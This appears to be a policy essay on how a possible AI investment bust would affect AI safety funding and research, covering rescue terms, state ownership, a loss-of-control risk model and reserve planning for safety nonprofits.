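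The more serious version might begin when a data centre company missed its loan payments. The funds that had lent to it would write down the loans and limit withdrawals, as Blue Owl did early in 2026 when its investors became nervous. Insurers and pension funds that needed cash would then have to sell other bonds, which would raise borrowing costs for companies unconnected to AI. Banks that had lent to the funds might cut back too. By then, ministers might feel they had to act whether or not the borrowers deserved help.

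This chain is plausible, but AI debt is still fairly small. Companies had issued $568 billion of it by September 2026, compared with roughly $10 trillion of American home mortgages in 2008. The failure of a few small cloud companies probably wouldn't force a rescue, but serious trouble at Nvidia or a hyperscaler might, because so many other companies depend on their orders and guarantees.

### Ramzanali's plan and the case against rescue

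Ramzanali said in Tech Policy Press' *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* that he was not convinced there was a bubble when he began his paper, but that the research persuaded him AI's finances were in bad shape. He wants Congress to refuse to bail out AI companies, other technology companies or the financial firms that backed them. If the government does help any of them, he thinks the public should get something of similar value in return, such as shares.

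Some of his other proposals would change who pays for AI. If circular financing helps cause a crash, he would ban chipmakers and cloud companies from buying shares in their own customers. He expects them to pay out the money to their shareholders instead. Many shareholders might still invest in AI but spread their money more widely, so that one failure would do less damage. He would also have the government fund AI research for public purposes, which could include safety research, when companies stopped paying for it.

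He also wants utility-style regulation of large digital companies, a new agency to oversee AI and digital markets, and a ban on surveillance-based advertising. The ban could slow AI more than his rules on finance, because advertising profits would otherwise let Google and Meta keep building data centres after lenders withdrew.

The case against a rescue draws heavily on the 2008 financial crisis. *We Must Prepare For an AI Bubble Now*, an essay in TIME, argues that the government saved banks but did too little for homeowners, and that the resulting anger fed populism on the left and right. The biggest banks ended up bigger than before. Economists add that investors who expect a rescue will lend too cheaply to risky projects. People who want to slow AI also object that a rescue would fund the work they want stopped.

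But if governments let a developer collapse, it might lay off the people who keep its models secure, and its creditors might sell the models to the highest bidder. Governments also find it hard to keep a promise not to intervene. In September 2008 the United States let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and the next day it rescued the insurer AIG.

Governments could rescue some firms and let others fail. For example, they could lend to insurers and banks while an AI developer went through bankruptcy, with the court or a regulator keeping the developer's security staff in place. This would protect savers and keep the models secure, while shareholders took the losses.

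### What a rescue could demand

A company with no other source of money will accept almost any terms. The American government took a stake of nearly 80 percent in AIG in return for its first loan, of $85 billion. In 2009 it forced out the chief executive of General Motors before agreeing to further aid, and later took 61 percent of the company. A government rescuing an AI developer could demand a place for its own evaluators, strict security for the models and a limit on the computing power used to make them more capable. A loan agreement could impose all this within days, far sooner than the SAFE AI Act could.

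But such conditions usually end when the company repays the loan. In June 2009, ten large American banks repaid $68 billion of aid, partly to escape limits on pay. An AI developer would be best able to repay once investors had returned and its models were improving quickly again, which is when the conditions would matter most.

A "golden share" could last longer. This special share lets a government veto particular decisions without owning much of the company. The United States obtained one in 2025 when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government block the release of a dangerous model long after the company had paid its debts, though a later government might choose not to use it.

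Ordinary shares of the kind Ramzanali suggests would do much less for safety. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel without asking for a board seat. A stake like that gives the public some of the profits but little control. It could also make officials reluctant to pass rules that would lower the share price.

### Military contracts and state ownership

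Military contracts would be a less visible way to support AI companies. So far they have been small. In July 2025 the Pentagon offered four developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, or about 0.4 percent of OpenAI's current annual sales. Such contracts would have to be much larger to replace private investment at the largest companies, but they could keep a smaller developer in business.

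A developer that accepts that help could lose its say over how the armed forces use its models. Anthropic refused to agree that the government could use its models for any lawful purpose, a term that could have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, according to Nolan. Anthropic could afford to lose this business, but a developer a few weeks from bankruptcy would find it much harder to refuse such terms.

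Nolan also lists nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's filing. Buying a healthy developer would be very expensive. Nolan reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Even after an 80 percent fall, buying it would cost about $350 billion, more than the entire CHIPS Act. The government could take over an insolvent developer far more cheaply, as it did with AIG, because the shares would be worth almost nothing.

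If the government took over all the leading American AI companies, state ownership could end the race between them, and officials could then slow the work without passing a law. Taking over only one would leave the others racing. Either way, a state project would probably be more secretive and more concerned with military advantage, so outside researchers would see less of its models. Competition with China could also push officials to hurry, much as competition between companies does now.

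## Which kinds of safety work would gain or lose, and what to prepare

A bust could eliminate safety researchers' jobs at AI companies but also make chips cheap enough for university groups to rent. Different kinds of safety work depend on company budgets, donors' wealth, a shortage of chips, public concern, or the belief that AI is advancing fast. Each scenario would remove a different set of these conditions.

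The ratings in this table are inferences. Evidence from other industries, past crashes and this autumn's politics supports some of them, but AI safety work has not yet gone through a long bust.

| Kind of work | Depends mostly on | Repricing | Credit-led bust | Revenue-led bust | Capability-led bust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research inside companies | Company budgets | Little change | Large loss | Fewer staff, more spare chips | Fewer staff, more spare chips |
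| Independent research | Donors' wealth | Loss if donors hold the wrong shares | Loss | Loss, partly offset by cheap chips | Loss, partly offset by cheap chips |
| Outside testing and auditing | Companies' consent, donors' wealth | Little change | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Rules based on control of chips | Scarce chips in few hands | Little change | Small loss | Loss | Large loss |
| National legislation on advanced models | Public concern, visible progress | Little change | Mixed | Mixed | Loss |
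| Campaigns for a pause or ban | Public concern | Little change | Possible gain | Possible gain | Less opposition, less urgency |
| International agreements | Belief that AI will be decisive | Little change | Mixed | Mixed | Easier to sign, less wanted |
| Defence against misuse | Attacks that people can already see | Little change | Little change | Little change | Small loss |
| Training new researchers | Donors' wealth, job prospects | Small loss | Less money, more applicants | Less money, more applicants | Large loss |

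### Research and testing

Safety research inside companies would lose most in a credit-led bust, when cash is short but customers still want the chips. When Anthropic listed, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A long bust would be a much harder test of that claim than the record share sale has been.

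Safety teams inside AI companies are also hard to replace. Few outsiders can study a model before its release, so if a company dismisses ten alignment researchers, ten people elsewhere couldn't easily take over their work.

How independent researchers fare depends a lot on which assets their donors own. Around 3 December Anthropic's shares rose 8.3 percent to a record close, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026), while bitcoin lost more than 13 percent in 24 hours. Those moves made donors on Anthropic's staff richer and donors with cryptocurrency fortunes poorer. In a revenue-led bust, cheap chips would help groups funded by either. Remmelt Ellen guessed that chips in existing data centres would last at least three years, long enough for independent groups to run some experiments they can't afford today.

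Outside testers need money and access, and a bust threatens both. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes how METR deliberately spread its funding across several donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. But METR can test unreleased models only when their developers agree. A developer short of cash might decide that it can't wait for the results, or it might welcome testing because a good report could reassure nervous customers. A law giving evaluators a right of access would protect this work better than adding more donors.

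### Rules, campaigns and treaties

Rules based on chips work because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make and most of which are in large data centres. A government can find out who has the chips and limit how they use them. In a revenue-led or capability-led bust, creditors would sell chips to whoever would pay, including buyers unknown to regulators.

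Lower prices would also let more people afford large training runs. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law, would then cost about $140 million, or $70 million if rents halved. Export controls would weaken less than domestic rules because they also cover used chips, though smugglers would have more sellers to choose from.

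Passing national laws on advanced AI models mostly depends on visible progress and public alarm, as this year's incidents showed. A downturn caused by tighter credit would leave both in place, but Congress would have other priorities. If the downturn happened because AI capabilities stalled, the public would no longer be alarmed.

Campaigns for a pause rely less on money made from AI than most safety work does, so a crash should reduce their funding less. Ellen's potential allies include privacy advocates, families targeted by deepfakes and some Christians, and most have grievances that don't depend on fast progress. A commenter on Ellen's post expected a crash to anger only investors, who are used to losing bets and wouldn't act on their anger. Whether the anger spread further would probably depend on whether ordinary savers lost money too. A capability-led bust would deliver part of the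 slowdown these campaigns want, but it would also give their supporters less reason to turn up.

The ratings for international agreements have the least evidence behind them. Governments find it easier to give up a technology they don't expect to need. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because its military saw little use for them, and signed a treaty banning them three years later. The Soviet Union signed too, then secretly expanded its programme. A bust might similarly make an AI treaty easier to sign, but it might also leave governments less willing to pay for inspections.

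A bust that hurt American developers much more than Chinese ones could make a treaty harder to reach. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A credit-led bust that delayed only American AI by eight months would erase much of that lead. American officials might then refuse to accept any limits until the US had regained it.

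### Misuse and training

Defence against misuse is the least exposed to a downturn, because attackers would keep the models they have already downloaded. Companies and governments also pay for much of their defence against hacking from ordinary security budgets. Defence against AI-assisted biological attacks relies more on donors, so it could lose more funding. In any bust, a failing developer might also stop watching for customers who misuse its models.

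Programmes that train new researchers would lose stipends just as more people with useful skills became available, and their graduates would still need jobs. In 2022 some people left well-paid jobs to start organisations with FTX's money, which disappeared within months. Anyone who expands a training programme now, relying on the wealth of Anthropic's staff, could repeat that mistake. In a capability-led bust, students would be better off if their programmes had taught skills with other uses, such as computer security or statistics.

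### Does a delay make AI safer?

Every scenario except a mild repricing would probably delay transformative AI. The delay would make AI safer only if people used the time to learn how to control it, and a bust would reduce funding for that work.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, offers a way to estimate what the time is worth. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at almost everything. A developer divides its computing power between customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. At any moment, the danger of an irreversible loss of control is

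(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger each month from running the current model, k is the danger from each step to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger. If the danger adds up to H over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figures for full speed, which are a period of 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. That chance makes H about 1.386.

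Now suppose a bust stops progress for a year at the start of this period. Computing power doesn't grow during that year, and afterwards the developer follows its original path. If safety knowledge grows by m a month during the bust, the total danger becomes

1.386 × e^(−12m) + 0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12m))/m.

The first term is the danger that remains on the later path. The second is the danger of running the existing model for another year, which starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as researchers learn more. When m is zero, the second term is simply 12 × 0.00235. Gan's figures for how quickly different amounts of computing power produce knowledge give these results:

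| Safety work during the year | m | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The developer moves all its capability research chips to safety | 0.186 | 15% |
| Safety research continues as usual | 0.086 | 40% |
| Safety research has half its usual chips | 0.074 | 45% |
| Safety research has no chips of its own | 0.043 | 57% |
| Nobody learns anything | 0 | 76% |

A year's delay with no learning is slightly worse than no delay. The loss from halving the chips looks small because Gan assumes that half of what a developer learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power. For example, staff can learn a good deal by studying models already in use. If the company also dismissed those staff, the result would move towards the bottom row.

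We can't conclude from the model that a year of delay is worth this much, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a year of ordinary work would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. That reduction is the AI Futures Project's judgment about a regime where outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. If safety research were half as productive, a year of ordinary work would leave the risk at 57 percent. Surveys of AI researchers also give much lower starting risks, with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The table is more useful for comparing the rows to see how much of the benefit depends on keeping safety work going.

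A bust would also slow progress rather than stop it cleanly, so developers would spend longer running each generation of models, including the dangerous ones. In Gan's calculations, a limit on research that stretched the 18 months to 30 raised the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points when safety research achieved nothing. With the usual amount of safety research, an extra month of delay stops being worth it about 16 months into the 18, because the current model is already so dangerous and little of the development path remains to protect.

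An earlier bust would avoid that problem, but safety researchers would be studying weaker models, and some of what they learned might not apply to stronger ones. If half of it no longer applied by the end of the period, moving all the capability research chips to safety for the first year would leave the risk at about 31 percent instead of 15.

Chips and ideas saved up during a bust could make progress unusually fast afterwards. Gan assumes that each step forward is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster steps are more dangerous, a sudden recovery could cancel some of the bust's benefit.

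The cheapest way to make a bust useful may be to keep paying the people who would otherwise stop working on safety. The preparations below are mainly meant to do that.

### Which preparations work in every scenario

| Preparation | Repricing | Credit-led bust | Revenue-led bust | Capability-led bust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer runway | Helps if donors lose money | Helps | Helps for part of the bust | Buys time to change course | Money sits idle |
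| Multi-year grants | Help | Help | Help | Help until they end | Some donors can withdraw |
| Selling donated shares early | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Gives up gains in a boom |
| Funders without AI wealth | Help | Help less in a recession | Help less in a recession | Help, if they stay interested | Slow to win over |
| Arguments without prices or near dates | Help a little | Help | Help | Essential | Less urgent |
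| Draft laws and rescue conditions | Rarely used | Most useful | Useful | Useful mainly in bankruptcies | Need an opening |
| Job offers for researchers | Rarely needed | Most useful | Useful | Useful, for fewer people | Salaries |

Kendeda Fund's *operating reserves for organizational resilience* cites a suggested minimum reserve of 25 percent of yearly expenses, or three months' worth, even at the lowest point of the year. Many American nonprofits have less than that, and only a minority have more than six months of cash, according to the National Council of Nonprofits' *Operating Reserves for Nonprofits*. Gellman (2020), in *Using Operating Reserves During a Crisis*, sets a target of six to 12 months for stronger organisations.

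The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, doesn't recommend a single level of reserves. In *Charity reserves*, it tells trustees to consider how reliable each source of income is, what they have promised to spend, and what would happen if they couldn't make up a shortfall. By that test, an organisation that gets most of its money from AI shareholders needs more than the usual target. It should count only unrestricted money, because a grant restricted to one project can't pay for the rest of the organisation. It should also keep its reserves in assets it can quickly turn into cash.

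Gellman warns that no reserve can protect an organisation from a medium-length or long downturn. An organisation with six months of reserves would have to make cuts during a credit-led bust lasting two or three years. Reserves are better used to give managers time to make those cuts in an orderly way.

Multi-year grants protect an organisation best when the donor pays up front or has already turned shares into cash inside a donor-advised fund. A promise from someone whose wealth is still in shares is weaker, as FTX's grantees learned. Longer grants would also save grant evaluators' time, which is scarce. By one estimate from spring 2026, only 30 to 60 people worldwide do serious evaluation of AI safety grants, and in a bust, many organisations would ask them for help at the same time.

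A charity that receives shares should usually sell them at once. A gift of 10,000 Anthropic shares would have brought in about $756,000 at the low on 24 November and $1.26 million at the close on 4 December. A charity that sold at the low would have missed that gain, but if the prices had come in the reverse order, a charity that budgeted for the higher figure and held its shares would have been about half a million dollars short. Donors can choose to take that risk with their own portfolios, but a charity with a payroll to meet has less reason to.

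Funders without AI wealth are hard to find, since many foundations own index funds that hold a lot of AI shares. Government grants and small regular donations vary less with the market, though small donors also give less in a recession. METR's approach of combining funding from several foundations is a reasonable start. Pollard reports that other nonprofits aren't counting on an immediate windfall from Anthropic, and quotes Kumar Garg, who runs an organisation that matches donors with scientific projects, saying that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

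Advocates can rewrite their arguments now with little effort. A briefing for senators that begins with July's break-in at Hugging Face would remain accurate if AI shares fell by 80 percent or nobody built AGI by 2035, while one that begins with a forecast for 2028 might not. Todd found that near-term forecasts persuade people best, so organisations could still discuss them with people choosing a career, as long as they present them as probabilities.

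Advocates need to draft laws and rescue conditions before a crisis, because officials may choose the terms of a rescue over a weekend. Most of this work takes a lawyer a few weeks. Advocates could also draft bankruptcy rules that would keep a developer's security staff in place, stop creditors from selling its models without approval, and make sellers of large numbers of chips report who bought them.

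Job offers need to be ready almost as quickly. Microsoft took over most of Inflection's staff in a single deal, and other rich companies would do the same in a bust. At $250,000 a person, including overheads, a $25 million fund could employ 100 researchers for a year, which would expand the 2025 AI safety community by up to a tenth. Few independent groups can match the pay at a leading developer, so the offers would mostly attract people who already wanted to do this work. Safety researchers should get the first offers. Some capability researchers might also switch, but others would take the salary and go back to capability work when investors returned.

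### An organisation with 20 staff

Suppose an organisation has 20 staff and a yearly budget of $5 million, of which $3.5 million (70 percent) comes from people whose wealth is in AI shares. If those donations halve, its income falls to $3.25 million. To keep spending $5 million, it has to find another $1.75 million a year, or about $146,000 a month.

Six months of reserves come to $2.5 million, and 18 months to $7.5 million. These reserves last much longer than six or 18 months, because the rest of the income keeps arriving.

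| What happens | Starting with 6 months of reserves | Starting with 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related income halves and the organisation makes no cuts | 17 months | 51 months |
| The same, but existing grants delay the fall by a year | 29 months | 63 months |
| The same as the first row, but the reserves are in AI shares and also halve | 9 months | 26 months |
| AI-related income stops completely | 9 months | 26 months |
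| AI-related income halves and four staff leave at once | 40 months | 10 years |

With six months of reserves and no cuts, the organisation would run out of money before even a short credit-led bust ended. With 18 months of reserves, it could get through a credit-led bust and most revenue-led ones without laying anyone off, but not a capability-led bust lasting five to eight years.

Cutting jobs early makes the reserve last much longer. Each employee costs $250,000 a year in this example, so letting four people go saves $1 million a year and extends the smaller reserve from 17 months to 40, ignoring severance pay. If the managers wait a year, they will have $750,000 left, less than two months of spending, and will have to cut seven jobs to balance the budget.

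Gellman suggests releasing 10 to 20 percent of reserves immediately, while the organisation adjusts, and then, after 60 to 90 days, another 5 to 10 percent of what remains. The first release would cover this organisation's shortfall for between seven weeks and three and a half months if it had six months of reserves, and for five to ten months if it had 18. Gellman also suggests keeping a minimum untouched, for example 60 percent of the reserve, to rebuild from. AI safety groups might reasonably set a lower minimum, since work done before transformative AI arrives may be worth far more than the organisation's survival afterwards.

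An organisation that spends $5 million a year would need another $5 million to extend its reserve from six months to 18. Saving that would take ten years at a tenth of its income a year, so it would have to ask donors for a one-off grant. If AI safety as a whole spends about $300 million a year, an extra year of reserves for every organisation would cost the same amount. That is about seven months of donations from Anthropic's staff and its matching programme, if those bring the field $500 million a year.

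That may be too much money to leave unspent. The Charity Commission warns that excessive reserves limit what a charity can achieve, and money saved for a crash in 2029 does no good if transformative AI arrives in 2028. A shared reserve held by a funder might work better, because the funder could spend it on whichever work mattered most when the crash came. It couldn't be much smaller than the separate reserves combined, since a crash would hit most organisations at the same time.

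### Signals and steps

Organisations can draft laws, change their arguments and ask donors which promises are firm without waiting for a trigger, because these steps cost little and do no harm if shares recover. Cutting jobs or moving a large sum is harder to undo, so it makes sense to decide in advance what would justify it. The thresholds below are judgments, and each organisation should adjust them to its own donors and work.

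| Signal | What it suggests | Step |
|---|---|---|
| The shares that main donors own stay 40 percent below the price assumed in the budget for three months | Donations will fall, whatever the cause | Stop hiring and release the first part of the reserve |
| Two or more hyperscalers cut their spending plans when they report results in early 2027 | Credit-led or revenue-led bust | Prepare job offers and set aside money for them |
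| A large AI borrower defaults, or AI companies can't sell bonds for several months | Credit-led bust | Send rescue and bankruptcy terms to officials and congressional staff |
| Sales at two leading developers fall for two quarters in a row | Revenue-led bust | Cut spending to match expected income |
| The price of renting chips halves | Too many data centres | Rent computing time for independent research and press for reports on chip buyers |
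| Two independent measures show almost no progress for nine months, despite larger training runs | Capability-led bust | Drop arguments that need near dates and plan for at least five years |
| A developer closes a safety team or cuts it by half | Safety work is losing out, in any scenario | Contact the staff within a week |
| Anthropic's staff become free to sell, by mid-May 2027 | Donors can now act | Ask for reserves and multi-year grants, and sell donated shares on receipt |

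Nvidia's share price would be a poor trigger for most safety groups. It had nearly halved by 20 November, yet two weeks later Anthropic's shares were at a record. Postponed bond sales are also a weak signal, since AI shares kept rising for three months after some companies postponed theirs in July. Of the signals in the table, OpenAI's flat revenue came closest to a warning in early December, but revenue hadn't fallen and only one developer was affected.

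Organisations also need a rule for spending reserves faster if AI progress accelerates. Runaway progress would make next year's work more valuable than the following year's, and it might happen while donors were still getting richer. Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company to its Public Benefit Fund each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Canelakes puts the next threshold near $124.50 a share, slightly below the closing price on 4 December. Anthropic hasn't explained how it will measure these milestones, so charities shouldn't budget for the money. But if independent tests showed AI progress accelerating while Anthropic's value rose, a safety group with 18 months of reserves would have good reason to start spending them.
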